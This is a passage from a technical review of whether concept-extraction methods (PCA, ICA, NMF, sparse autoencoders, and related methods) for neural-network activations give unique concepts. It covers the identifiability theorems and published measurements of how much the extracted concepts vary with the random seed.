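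The Sobol indices in CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues compute by multiplying each code by a random number between 0 and 1, also differ between the runs. For the third image, the two concepts get 80% and 20% in run 1, because 6² and 3² are in that proportion, and 100% and 0% in run 2. TCAV gives the same results in both runs, 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second, because it depends only on whether the score rises. But with weights of (3, −1), TCAV would give the second concept 0 in run 1 and 1 in run 2.

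The dictionary also determines the effect of editing a concept. Squires and Ravikumar warn that the same edit changes the activations differently under each extraction. Deleting the second concept from the third image leaves (3, 0) under run 1, which doubles the class score to 6, but leaves (2, 1) under run 2, which keeps the score at 3. The removal test that Li applied to matched concepts would detect this difference in only one of the two pairs. Over the three images, the squared difference between the removal effects is exactly a quarter of the first effect's squared size for the first pair, which just passes, and equal to it for the second pair, which fails.

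*When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2022) describes a standard pretrained classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Its explanation included "darkness" as a relevant concept, and most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures turned out to have dark backgrounds. If the extraction had blended darkness and, for example, a round glowing shape into one concept, the analyst might have blamed the lamp's shape and never checked the backgrounds.

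Some concept scores are designed to depend on the whole dictionary. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) first score a set of concepts by how much of the model's accuracy above chance it preserves. They then divide this total among the concepts with Shapley values, a rule from game theory that averages what each concept adds to the possible subsets of the others. In their example, a model outputs whether an odd number of $m$ independent yes-or-no concepts are present. With all $m$ concepts in the set, the total is 1 and each concept gets $1/m$. If a run misses one, the rest predict no better than chance, so the total and every share drop to 0, even though the remaining concepts have not changed.

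### Inputs that show one concept alone

Two more images can settle the three-image example. Suppose their activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Run 1's concepts fit both, but run 2's need a negative code:

$$(1,0) = \tfrac{2}{3}(2,1) - \tfrac{1}{3}(1,2)$$

This rules out run 2's solution for NMF. If we keep run 2's vectors fixed and require non-negative codes, each new image adds a squared error of at least 0.2. CRAFT computes codes for new images this way, using non-negative least squares with a fixed dictionary. An analyst can therefore test two dictionaries on new images without repeating the extraction.

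On the line from 0 to 1, the new images are at the two ends, so the concepts must be there too. Gillis and Rajkó note that, for two concepts, the exact factorisation is unique only if there are images at both ends. Images near the ends still limit where the concepts can be. For example, an image with activations (10, 1) would keep the first concept within 6 degrees of (1, 0).

A similar requirement in satellite image analysis is the pure-pixel assumption that, for every material on the ground, some pixel shows only that material. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces the idea to that field. The counterpart for a neural network is an input that shows only one concept, such as a crop of lawn with no dog in it. Cropping should make such inputs more common, though a picture that looks pure to a person need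 not be pure in the network's activations.

But pure inputs are not always enough. In run 2's factorisation, the first image contains only (2, 1) and the second only (1, 2). If the network did use those two concepts, any number of further images made from them would still fit (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two new images settle the matter because their activations contain zeros, which puts them at the edge of what non-negativity allows. For larger dictionaries, a guarantee of this kind therefore requires each concept to have an input where it appears alone and a number in the layer that is non-zero for that concept only. *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering* (2026) shows that when both conditions hold, a set of rows and columns in the activation matrix forms a diagonal block, as the two new images do here. Gillis and Rajkó consider the double requirement rather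 strong and say that most data sets do not meet it.

Concepts that occur together cause trouble for a related reason. Suppose that whiskers never appear without ears in the probe data. Write $u_1$ and $v_1$ for the codes and vector of "ears", and $u_2$ and $v_2$ for those of "whiskers". Then

$$u_1v_1^\top + u_2v_2^\top = (u_1-\varepsilon u_2)v_1^\top + u_2(v_2+\varepsilon v_1)^\top,$$

and for a small enough positive $\varepsilon$ no code becomes negative. The new "whiskers" vector contains some ears, and the codes for ears are lower to compensate. Gillis and Rajkó use this construction to prove that a factorisation cannot be unique if one concept is present wherever another is. In the three-image example both concepts are present in every image under run 1, and an $\varepsilon$ of 1/2 turns (0, 1) into (1/2, 1), which has the same direction as run 2's (1, 2). A single photograph of whiskers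 with the ears out of view would block the change, because its code for ears would have to fall below zero.

Even all five images together do not determine which concepts an SAE finds, because its concept vectors may have negative entries and its dictionary can be larger than the number of true concepts. The dictionary (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) also reconstructs all five exactly, with non-negative codes and at most two concepts per image. For example, (2, 1) is 1.5·(1, 1) + 0.5·(1, −1), and (1, 0) is 0.5·(1, 1) + 0.5·(1, −1). A simple encoder can compute these codes. For an image (x, y), they are (x + y)/2 for (1, 1), (x − y)/2 for (1, −1) and (y − x)/2 for (−1, 1), with negative values set to zero. The training objective of a TopK SAE with $k = 2$ therefore does not favour (1, 0) and (0, 1) over this dictionary, whose vectors are all at least 45 degrees from both.

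Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in a trained model in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained it on synthetic activations made from four known directions. The loss fell to about zero, but the learned directions did not line up with the true ones. Their accompanying analysis uses an approximate loss that counts only inputs with a single true concept active, so in that setting such inputs were not enough to identify the true concepts.

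### Exact ambiguity or a local minimum

Runs can also differ because one of them stopped at a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. The k-means runs that end with a worse clustering are an example. A better optimiser or more restarts can fix a local minimum, but will only produce more solutions when the factorisation is ambiguous.

Linear autoencoders, which are SAEs without the sparsity, show the ambiguity on its own. Their encoder and decoder are plain matrices. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, proved that all the minima are equally good and describe the same subspace, the one that PCA finds. Every other point where training could stall is a saddle, where moving in some direction still lowers the loss. Two fully trained runs will therefore agree on the subspace and can differ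 only by an invertible $Q$. Penalising large weights in the encoder and decoder restricts $Q$ to rotations and reflections, which can still change every concept vector.

Tang and colleagues give an example of the opposite case. The true concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input shows one of them, and the SAE can learn two concepts. Its first concept responds to both inputs and rebuilds each as (1/2, 1/2). Its second concept is "dead" (it never responds). The total squared error is 1, although 0 is possible. Neither adjusting the decoder alone nor making small adjustments to the encoder alone reduces the error. For the decoder, this is because (1/2, 1/2) is already the best compromise. The second concept stays dead because it gets no signal from training.

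They call this a partial minimum, which is a weaker condition than a local minimum because changing the encoder and decoder together might still reduce the error. They prove that there is a partial minimum for every way of grouping the true concepts, provided that an encoder can produce the grouping and at least one learned concept covers several true ones. For example, one learned concept might respond only to Border Collies and another to all other dog breeds, and a second run could plausibly single out huskies instead.

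Tang and colleagues trained two SAEs on a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, one normally and one in which they periodically restarted the dead concepts. The second had reached a lower loss after 30,000 steps. The first may have been stuck, or it may only have been training more slowly.

The first step in finding out which problem a pair of runs has is to compare their losses on the same activations, with the same number of concepts and any sparsity penalty included. In the three-image example, both losses are 0, so the difference between the runs is an exact ambiguity. In the example with the dead concept, a second run might reach 0 while the first stays at 1, in which case the first has the worse solution. Equal losses do not always mean mixing. For example, k-means with two clusters can split the four corners of a square into left and right or into top and bottom with the same error, but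 no gradual change leads from one split to the other.

The second step is to start one run from the other's solution. If the run that ended with the higher loss now stays at the lower-loss solution, its original starting point caused the higher loss. If the losses were equal and each run stays at the other's solution, both solutions are valid. If the restarted run moves away and the loss keeps falling, neither run had converged. A popular NMF algorithm updates each entry by multiplying it, so zeros stay zero. Run 2's codes contain two zeros, so a restart from its solution could appear stuck for that reason alone. Replacing zeros with small positive numbers before the restart avoids this.

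Many real cases will fall between the two. Suppose 10,000 images resemble the original three, and only two have activations of (1, 0) and (0, 1). Run 1's concepts are then the only exact solution, but run 2's add a total squared error of only 0.4, or 0.00004 per image. An optimiser that stops once improvements become small could finish at either pair of concepts or anywhere in between, and the reported losses would match to several decimal places.

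## Assumptions under which the concepts are unique

Since the reconstruction error cannot choose between a dictionary and its mixtures, some further assumption has to. Leemann and colleagues give a common form for what it must achieve. They suppose that each image has true amounts $z$ of $K$ components, and that the network's activations $e$ are a linear function of these amounts, $e = Dz$, so the columns of $D$ are the true concept vectors. An extraction returns a matrix $M$ that converts activations back into amounts. It identifies the components if, for every input,

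$$Me = PSz,$$

where $P$ only reorders the components and $S$ only rescales them. Since $Me = MDz$, everything depends on the matrix $Q = MD$. If an assumption rules out every $Q$ except reorderings and rescalings, any two runs that meet the method's criterion must return the same concepts.

### Uncorrelated concepts at right angles

PCA identifies the components if they are uncorrelated, their variances are all different and not zero, and their concept vectors have length 1 and are at right angles. Under these conditions both $D$ and $M$ preserve lengths and angles, so $Q$ must be a rotation or reflection. The covariance matrix of the true amounts, $\Sigma$, is diagonal, and PCA makes its codes uncorrelated, so $Q\Sigma Q^\top$ must be diagonal too. Each row of $Q$ is therefore an eigenvector of $\Sigma$. Because the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ are all different, its eigenvectors lie along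 the coordinate axes, so each row of $Q$ picks out a single component.

If all the variances equal $\sigma^2$, this argument collapses, because

$$Q(\sigma^2 I)Q^\top = \sigma^2 QQ^\top = \sigma^2 I$$

for every rotation $Q$. Nearly equal variances cause trouble in practice. For two concepts with sample variances $a$ and $b$ and sample covariance $c$, PCA turns its vectors away from the true ones by an angle $\theta$ with $\tan 2\theta = 2c/(a-b)$. Suppose the variances are 1.05 and 1.00. In a sample of 400 images, two uncorrelated concepts will typically show a covariance of around 0.05 by chance, and that is enough to turn both vectors by 32 degrees. Another 400 images may turn them the other way.

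Correlated concepts are a worse problem because repeating the extraction doesn't reveal the error. If "ears" and "whiskers" have equal variances and any positive correlation, PCA on enough data returns their sum and their difference, each 45 degrees from both true vectors. Repeated runs will return these same vectors, and their cosine of 0.707 with the true ones would pass the usual threshold of 0.7 for a match.

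An analyst can check the variances, since PCA reports them. But the analyst can't use PCA's output to check whether the concepts are uncorrelated or their vectors perpendicular, because PCA returns uncorrelated codes and perpendicular vectors for any data. Leemann and colleagues think perpendicular concept vectors are unlikely in practice.

### Independent concepts

Independent component analysis (ICA) requires the codes to be statistically independent instead of requiring right angles. Independence means that the value of one code gives no information about the others. Leemann and colleagues adapt a theorem by Comon to show that if the true components are independent, at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and $D$ is invertible, then any $M$ that produces independent codes satisfies $Me = PSz$.

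ICA requires the codes to be independent, which rules out rotations that PCA cannot. For example, if two independent components are each spread evenly between −1 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees gives the codes $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt2$. These codes are still uncorrelated and have the same variances as the original components. But when the first code is at its maximum of $\sqrt2$, both components must equal 1, so the second code must be 0. The rotated codes are therefore dependent, so ICA rules them out.

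With two Gaussians of equal variance there is nothing to detect. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(-\frac{z_1^2+z_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. A rotation keeps that distance, so the rotated codes are again two independent Gaussians with the same variance. Unequal variances would rescue PCA here, but not ICA, which is free to rescale the components to equal variance and then rotate them.

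ICA's assumptions are easier to test than PCA's. If the returned codes are clearly dependent, either the activations have no independent components or the search failed to find them. But real concepts are often dependent. Leemann and colleagues give the examples of height and weight, and the colours of a bird's wings and head.

### Non-negative concepts and near-pure examples

Donoho and Stodden (2003) showed in *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?* that NMF can be unique only if the data contains at least one zero. If every number is strictly positive, the coordinate axes are a valid set of concept vectors, but so are axes moved slightly inwards, as in the three-image example.

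They also proved that NMF with the right number of concepts has exactly one solution for some collections of images built from parts, such as limbs that can be in several positions. This holds when each image is a non-negative sum of parts in particular positions, each part in each position has a pixel that nothing else switches on, and the collection contains every combination of positions.

To test this, Donoho and Stodden drew 256 stick figures with a fixed torso and four limbs, each in one of four positions. NMF separated all 16 limb positions, but faint copies of the torso appeared in several of them. The torso violates the assumptions because it never changes. Every image shows the left arm in exactly one position, so adding the torso to all four left-arm concepts reproduces it exactly in every image. Splitting the torso between the concepts for the left arm and those for a leg works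 equally well, and a second run could split it differently. A layer whose activations share a large common offset could have the same problem.

The pure examples described earlier, in which one concept appears alone, are stricter than necessary. For three concepts, rescale each image's codes to add up to 1 and plot the images in a triangle, with a pure example of each concept at each corner. Uniqueness does not require images at the corners. It is enough if the outline of the images encloses the circle that touches each side of the triangle at its midpoint, apart from a technical condition for borderline cases. For $m$ concepts, this "sufficiently scattered" condition requires that the images' codes can be combined, with non-negative weights, into every vector $x$ that satisfies

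$$\sum_j x_j \ge \sqrt{m-1}\,\|x\|.$$

An exact NMF is unique if both the codes and the concept vectors are sufficiently scattered. When a mixing matrix $Q$ keeps all the codes and concept vectors non-negative, the condition on the codes implies that $|\det Q| \le 1$ after a suitable rescaling, and the condition on the concept vectors implies that $|\det Q^{-1}| \le 1$. The two determinants multiply to 1, so both have absolute value 1. The technical condition then allows $Q$ only to reorder the concepts.

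The theorem applies to any factorisation a run returns, so an analyst can test whether its condition holds without knowing the true concepts. The test is NP-hard in general, but Gillis and Luce (2024), in *Checking the Sufficiently Scattered Condition using a Global Non-Convex Optimization Software*, found that a commercial solver can handle up to a few dozen concepts. With ten or fewer, it took under seven seconds on average. The limit of a few dozen is high enough for the 25 concepts of an ACE-sized dictionary but far too low for the thousands in an SAE.

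Counting zeros rules out many cases. With 25 concepts, each concept must be absent from at least 24 images, and its vector must have at least 24 zeros. The codes often meet this requirement, but *Bounded Simplex-Structured Matrix Factorization* (2022) notes that the other factor, which here holds the concept vectors, often doesn't in applications such as imaging. CRAFT probably makes the requirement harder to meet because it averages activations over each crop, and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if all of them are.

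Failing the test does not prove that a second solution exists. Gillis and Rajkó give an example that, up to scale, has these four rows of activations:

$$(0,4,2,2),\quad (2,2,0,4),\quad (3,1,1,3),\quad (1,3,3,1)$$

The only exact NMF with three concepts uses (0, 1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1). Every row mixes two concepts, so there are no pure examples. The second concept is absent from only one row, although the quick count requires two. Gillis and Rajkó also prove that one concept can be unique even when others are not, and give an algorithm that looks for such concepts. All these results assume an exact factorisation, but in practice a factorisation leaves an error.

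### Sparse codes in many combinations

An SAE usually has more concepts than the layer has dimensions, so $D$ has no inverse, the results for PCA and ICA do not apply, and uniqueness has to come from sparsity. In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) assume that each input contains at most $k$ of the $m$ concepts. They also assume that no two different codes with at most $k$ non-zero entries give the same activations, which they call the spark condition. Given enough varied inputs, any dictionary of $m$ vectors that rebuilds the activations using at most $k$ vectors per input must then be the true one, up to order and scale.

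For $k=1$, each input lies along the line of a single concept, so any other dictionary that reproduces the inputs must have a vector on each of the $m$ lines. It has only $m$ vectors, so these are the same concepts. For $k=2$, inputs that contain "tree" and "sidewalk" in varying amounts fill a plane, and those that contain "tree" and "bench" fill another. Any other dictionary must reproduce both planes, which meet only along the line of "tree".

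The number of inputs in these guarantees grows rapidly with $k$. If the codes are drawn at random, $k+1$ inputs for every possible combination of $k$ concepts are enough, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ inputs in total for $m$ concepts. For 3,840 concepts, this is 22 million inputs at $k=2$ and about 40 quadrillion at $k=5$.

Uniqueness can also hold when the inputs cover only some combinations of concepts. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) arranges the concepts in a square grid and uses only the combinations formed by its rows and columns. Each concept is then the only one that its row and column share. For 16 concepts taken four at a time, this requires 8 combinations instead of 1,820. The number of inputs that guarantees uniqueness for every dictionary satisfying the spark condition falls from 13.2 million to 43,688. For noisy data, the paper bounds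 how far the recovered dictionary can be from the true one.

Sparsity has no effect if $k$ is too large. In the earlier example of an SAE that rebuilt five images with the vectors (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), there were two true concepts and $k$ was also 2, so every possible input met the sparsity limit.

Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of one size, but an SAE user doesn't know the true number of concepts. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) also compares dictionaries that differ in size or sparsity. They assume a true dictionary of $M$ concepts, at most $K$ of them active per input, and a stronger version of the spark condition that keeps different sparse codes well apart. The inputs must also be "K-rich", meaning that for every choice of $K$ concepts, no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the codes that occur. They prove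 in Theorem 1 that no other dictionary of the same size and sparsity describes the activations exactly. No dictionary that uses fewer concepts per input does so either, and one with fewer concepts in total must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

In their example, someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". This saves a word when describing the two together, but describing a tree on its own then takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk".

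The theorem doesn't cover dictionaries that are too large. An SAE with spare capacity could store "sidewalktree" alongside "tree" and "sidewalk", because nothing in its training enforces the condition on the dictionary. A further result, the recovery principle, deals with dictionaries that are too small. Probe data also can't confirm richness, which is a claim about everything the network could receive. When $K$ is 2 or more, any finite set of inputs fits into finitely many lines, one through each input, so no finite sample is K-rich.

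Hierarchies also make directions non-unique, but in a milder way. Suppose "dog" is active whenever "husky" is. The change described earlier for ears and whiskers then also works in reverse, so one can subtract some of the dog vector from the husky vector and raise the dog codes to compensate. Peng and colleagues point out that both concepts remain active on exactly the same inputs. Two runs could therefore produce husky concepts that are active on the same photographs but have vectors that don't match.

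### Concepts that affect different pixels

Leemann and colleagues wanted a guarantee for dependent concepts, so they made assumptions about how images are generated rather than about the statistics of the codes. They say that images have disjoint mechanisms if a tiny change in one component never affects the same pixels as a tiny change in another. For example, a bird's wings, legs and head occupy different pixels.

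The extraction uses only the encoder (the part of the network that turns an image into activations), so the encoder has to preserve this pattern. The paper calls an encoder faithful if it meets two requirements. First, a linear map must be able to recover the true components $z$ from the activations. Formally, $f(g(z)) = Dz$ with $D$ invertible, where $g$ makes the image and $f$ is the encoder. Second, the encoder must be "lazy", meaning that its activations stay the same under small changes to the image that no change in the components could produce.

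Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) looks for an $M$ whose codes depend on non-overlapping pixels. Let $J$ hold the gradients of the activations with respect to the pixels, so that $MJ$ holds the gradients of the codes. DMA takes absolute values, scales each row to length 1 and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left\| R\,R^\top - I \right\|_F^2,$$

where $R$ is the resulting matrix. For a faithful encoder and disjoint mechanisms, a perfect score at a single image is enough to guarantee $Me = PSz$. A code that mixed "wing" and "head" would have gradients in both regions. Because $M$ is invertible, some other code would also have to depend on one of these regions, and the two would overlap.

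Colour and width of the same object overlap in the image, so DMA cannot separate them. Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) allows overlap and requires only that the gradients be at right angles. Because this requirement is weaker, IMA also needs the strengths of the components' gradients to change by different ratios between two images. This condition plays the same role as unequal variances in PCA, and the proofs use the same lemma. Without it, concepts for the left and right halves of the sky could equally well be replaced by concepts for the upper and lower halves.

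An analyst can compute a real network's gradients and see how much they overlap. But the true image-making process is unknown, so an analyst can't directly test whether it has disjoint mechanisms or whether the encoder is faithful to it. Laziness in particular is doubtful for ordinary classifiers, since pixel changes too small for a person to notice can alter their output.

### How well the pixel criteria work

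Leemann and colleagues first checked the theorems on two artificial data sets with exactly faithful encoders. On the first, which had bars in separate places but violated IMA's extra condition, only DMA recovered the components perfectly. On the second, which had a single bar that changed colour, width and position, only IMA succeeded.

They then trained encoders from four types of autoencoder designed to separate components on their own. The training data was Shapes3D, a set of computer-generated scenes with six components such as floor colour, object size and orientation, with two of the components made correlated. They scored the extracted concepts with DCI, which runs from 0 to 1 and is highest when each concept predicts exactly one true component. For one encoder trained with floor and background colours correlated, the encoder's own axes scored 0.497, PCA 0.263, ICA 0.574, IMA 0.617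 and DMA 0.641. DMA scored highest in 11 of the 12 combinations of encoder and correlated pair. In the twelfth, the encoder's own axes scored 0.712 and DMA 0.556.

When Leemann and colleagues gave the components a Gaussian distribution, which ICA cannot handle in theory, DMA and IMA scored on average 0.145 above the encoder's own axes. The advantage disappeared above a correlation of 0.85, possibly because the encoder had merged the two components. Photographs of a robot arm were also harder, with no score reaching 0.4 and the encoders' own axes scoring best in 5 of 12 cases. Leemann and colleagues attribute these results to poorly trained encoders, which also reconstructed the images badly.

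Another experiment is closer to ordinary concept extraction because it used a classifier. The network sorted Shapes3D images into eight classes defined by four components, and its activations were six-dimensional.

| Method | No correlation | Moderate correlation | Stronger | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's own axes | 0.286 | 0.247 | 0.244 | 0.238 |
| PCA | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.376 | 0.238 |
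| ICA | 0.652 | 0.311 | 0.309 | 0.409 |
| IMA | 0.266 | 0.333 | 0.302 | 0.295 |
| DMA | 0.369 | 0.392 | 0.411 | 0.435 |

ICA did much better than the others when its assumption held, but its score fell by about half when it didn't. DMA led in every correlated case, though often only slightly, and a score of 0.435 means the components were far from identified.

The last test used a ResNet-50 classifier trained on photographs of 200 bird species. The true components are unknown, so Leemann and colleagues matched each concept to the closest of 312 attributes that people had annotated, such as "primary colour: white", and measured the rank correlation. For the single best concept, PCA scored highest at 0.789, and DMA scored 0.701. Averaged over the top 30 concepts, DMA scored 0.559, ACE 0.527, PCA 0.440 and ICA 0.390. ConceptSHAP, the method of Yeh and colleagues, scored 0.545, close to DMA,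 although it has no guarantee.

Choosing the best of 312 attributes makes every method look better than it is, and PCA and ICA did little better than random directions. These experiments also don't measure stability directly, because the repeated runs used newly trained networks.

### When no method can succeed

All the guarantees so far assume that activations are a linear function of the concepts. Without this assumption, independence is not enough to make the concepts unique, as Locatello and colleagues showed in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Any two or more independent components with a probability density can be transformed in infinitely many ways so that every new component depends on every old one, yet the data have exactly the same distribution. A method that uses only the data cannot distinguish between the two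 sets of components, so it must fail for at least one of them.

One such transformation stretches each component until it has a Gaussian distribution, rotates the Gaussians and then undoes the stretching. It works even for the evenly spread components that ICA separated above, because ICA's theorem assumes linear mixing and this transformation is nonlinear.

*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that the theorem holds even with unlimited data, but adds that it ignores any structure that real data may have. Such structure might lead a particular model to settle on the true components, so the theorem doesn't rule out success in practice. That success must still come from assumptions about the data and the method. For concept extraction, the main assumption is linearity, which activations alone cannot confirm when the concepts are unknown.

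Two concepts that always occur together in the same proportion defeat every method that sees only the activations, even in the linear case. If $z_1 = z_2$ for every input, then for any vector $w$

$$z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 = z_1(d_1+d_2) = z_1(d_1+w) + z_2(d_2-w).$$

The probe data determine only the sum $d_1+d_2$, so one run might return it as a single concept and another might split it arbitrarily.

If two concepts always appear together, sparsity cannot separate them, even when their amounts vary separately. Every subspace that contains one also contains the other, so no intersection of subspaces isolates either. Sparsity can separate them only if some inputs contain one concept without the other.

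### The best solution and the one a run finds

These theorems describe solutions that meet a criterion exactly, but they don't establish whether a run will find one. Standard PCA finds one because its algorithm computes the optimum directly. Exact NMF is NP-hard in general, and SAEs rely on gradient descent, which isn't guaranteed to reach the optimum. In a theorem by Ghosh and colleagues, two SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge to the same concepts if they share the same objective, their samples represent the same distribution, the best solution is unique, and training approaches that solution. Identifiability guarantees only that the best solution is unique.

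Leemann and colleagues saw the effect of the fourth assumption. They changed the data set of separate bars so that both DMA and IMA had a unique correct solution, then ran 500 steps of gradient descent on each. Without noise in the gradients, both scored above 0.9. With noise, both scored lower, and IMA consistently scored slightly below DMA, although the theory applies equally to both.

DMA's score also depended on the number of steps. In the Shapes3D test with correlated floor and background colours, it scored 0.641 after 20,000 steps, with a standard error of 0.03 over five encoders. After 8,000 steps it scored 0.472, with a standard error of 0.14. The encoder's own axes scored higher than that, at 0.497.

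## How much the concepts change with the random seed

When only the seed changes, the share of SAE concepts that recur ranges from under 2% to over 90% in published results. Part of that range reflects real differences between dictionaries, and part comes from how the researchers trained the SAEs and counted recurring concepts.

### Two runs, then nine

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 concepts each on the output of one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. The SAEs differed only in their starting weights and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in the same order. Only 42% of the concepts counted as shared under their strict rule. A blog post by their research group, EleutherAI, gives about 53% for two TopK SAEs that also differed only in their starting weights.

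Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs with new seeds. On average, about 35% of an SAE's concepts had no match in any of the other eight. If each concept independently had a 58% chance of being absent from each of the other SAEs, only about 1% would be absent from all eight (0.58⁸ ≈ 0.013). So the same concepts must repeatedly fail to match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that such concepts tend to be rarely active.

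The share of unmatched concepts fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. This suggests that some concepts would stay unmatched no matter how many runs they added, although nine runs are few to extrapolate from.

On Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, two SAEs with about 131,000 concepts shared only 30% of them. The ratio of concepts to dimensions was the same as in the smaller models, but both the model and the dictionary were larger, so it is unclear which of the two lowered the overlap.

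### Higher agreement after a search over settings

Song and colleagues argue that SAEs can do better than in these results. They trained seven types of SAE on another layer of Pythia 160M, with 16,384 concepts, 500 million tokens and three seeds. The TopK SAEs had the highest average matched cosine, 0.82. Between two of the TopK runs, 83% of matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger language model, TopK SAEs with 65,536 concepts averaged 0.79 over two seeds.

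For each type of SAE, they tried several sparsity settings and reported the one with the highest agreement between runs. The figure of about 0.8 is therefore what an analyst can get by searching for stable settings. Someone who picks the sparsity for other reasons, such as low reconstruction error, should expect less agreement.

### A dictionary of 15

The highest agreement comes from a very small dictionary. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, 2026) wanted a short list of the things a language model does when it reasons step by step, such as verifying an intermediate result. They averaged the activations over each sentence of the model's reasoning and trained TopK SAEs with very few concepts, at most three active per sentence.

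Five training runs of a 15-concept SAE for one model, Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, produced mostly the same concepts. On average across the ten pairs of runs, 14 of the 15 concepts (93.3%) had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886. Three of the runs agreed with one another on all 15 concepts, and the pair that agreed least still shared 12.

Venhoff and colleagues describe this as a replication of Paulo and Belrose's protocol, but their count is more lenient because they matched the concepts only once and did not require the encoder and decoder to agree. They also ran the test on only one of the nine reasoning models they studied. Still, a mean cosine of 0.886 is high under any of the matching rules, and the runs took different paths, since training stopped after between 17 and 35 passes through the data.

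### Vision models, where NMF is stable but coarse

Fel and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs with older factorisation methods on DINOv2. They ran each method four times with different seeds, using dictionaries of 2,000 concepts and keeping 90% of the codes at zero. The last column gives R², the percentage of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction explains.

| Method | Average matched cosine | R² |
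|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67 |
| Vanilla SAE | 0.710 | 84 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 90 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 90 |

The vanilla SAE (called standard or ReLU in other papers) encourages sparsity by penalising the size of the codes, while JumpReLU sets codes below a learned threshold to zero. Semi-NMF keeps the codes non-negative but allows negative entries in the concept vectors. Convex NMF builds each concept vector as a weighted combination of activations.

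In this table, methods with better reconstruction are always less stable. The two NMF variants return nearly the same concepts each time, but these concepts leave a third or more of the variation unexplained, so an analyst looking for something subtle in the network might not find it in either run. Archetypal SAEs, which the same paper introduces, show that the trade-off isn't inevitable. They scored 0.927 for stability with an R² of 89.

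Concept vectors from the NMF variants are also more similar by chance, because they are concentrated along a few directions. The paper measures this concentration with the stable rank, which is normally the total squared length of the vectors divided by the part that lies along their most common direction. The stable rank is 5.4 for semi-NMF and 142 for the TopK SAE, so a single direction accounts for 19% of the total in semi-NMF but only 0.7% in the SAE. If all the semi-NMF vectors point the same way along that direction, two otherwise unrelated ones would have an average cosine of about 0.19. That is far too low to explain a score of 0.925, but it means the gap to the SAEs is somewhat smaller than it looks.

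### Few seed tests of ACE, ICE and CRAFT

These NMF results don't carry over directly to ICE and CRAFT, because DINOv2's activations include negative numbers, which ordinary NMF can't handle. Tests that change only the seed seem to be rare for ACE, ICE and CRAFT. Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the stability of the algorithms behind them, k-means, PCA and NMF, but ran each one on different subsets of 1,000 images, so the data changed as well. *FACE* (2025), which presents another NMF-based method, reports scores for ACE, ICE and CRAFT averaged over five runs. These scores measure faithfulness and sparsity, which could be equally good in every run even if the concepts were different each time.

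*An optimal pairwise merge algorithm improves the quality and consistency* (2024) compares repeated runs of ordinary NMF on several data sets from outside neural networks, and finds that they can return different components with nearly the same error. Nothing suggests that NMF would behave differently on network activations.

The missing test can go wrong in two ways. Some NMF software calculates its starting matrices from the data instead of drawing them at random, so changing the seed changes little or nothing, and getting the same concepts again is not evidence that they are the only solution. In ACE, by contrast, a new seed may also change the random sample of images unless the analyst fixes the sample first.

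### Why the figures cannot be ranked

Two studies of layer 3 of Pythia 70M found very different shares of concepts that recur across seeds. Both used TopK SAEs trained with three seeds. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, used SAEs with 8,192 concepts. With 64 concepts active per token, 64% of the concepts had a close match in both of the other two runs. Jedryszek and Crook used SAEs with 16,384 concepts and found that under 2% were shared.

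Jedryszek and Crook used the strict rule, whereas Lim and colleagues only required a decoder vector with a cosine of at least 0.7. But this explains little of the gap, because fewer than 10% of Jedryszek and Crook's concepts passed even when only the decoder vectors had to match. Their dictionary was also twice as large, and the length of training may have differed. In the runs by Lim and colleagues, only 15% of the concepts were stable after 50 million tokens, compared with 76% after a billion. These figures leave out concepts that matched in just one of the other two runs. It is unclear which difference between the studies matters most.

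Small choices in the training code can matter as much as the model. In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment on handwritten digits, the lenient count fell from 48% to 3.6% when the SAEs were trained without two common defaults. One default starts the decoder as a copy of the encoder, and the other keeps every concept vector at length 1.

| Study | Model | Method and dictionary size | Matching rule and score | Result |
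|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M | TopK SAE, 32,768 | one-to-one, encoder and decoder cosines at least 0.7 | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | SAE, about 131,000 | same | 30% |
| Jedryszek and Crook | Pythia 70M | TopK SAE, 16,384 | same | under 2% |
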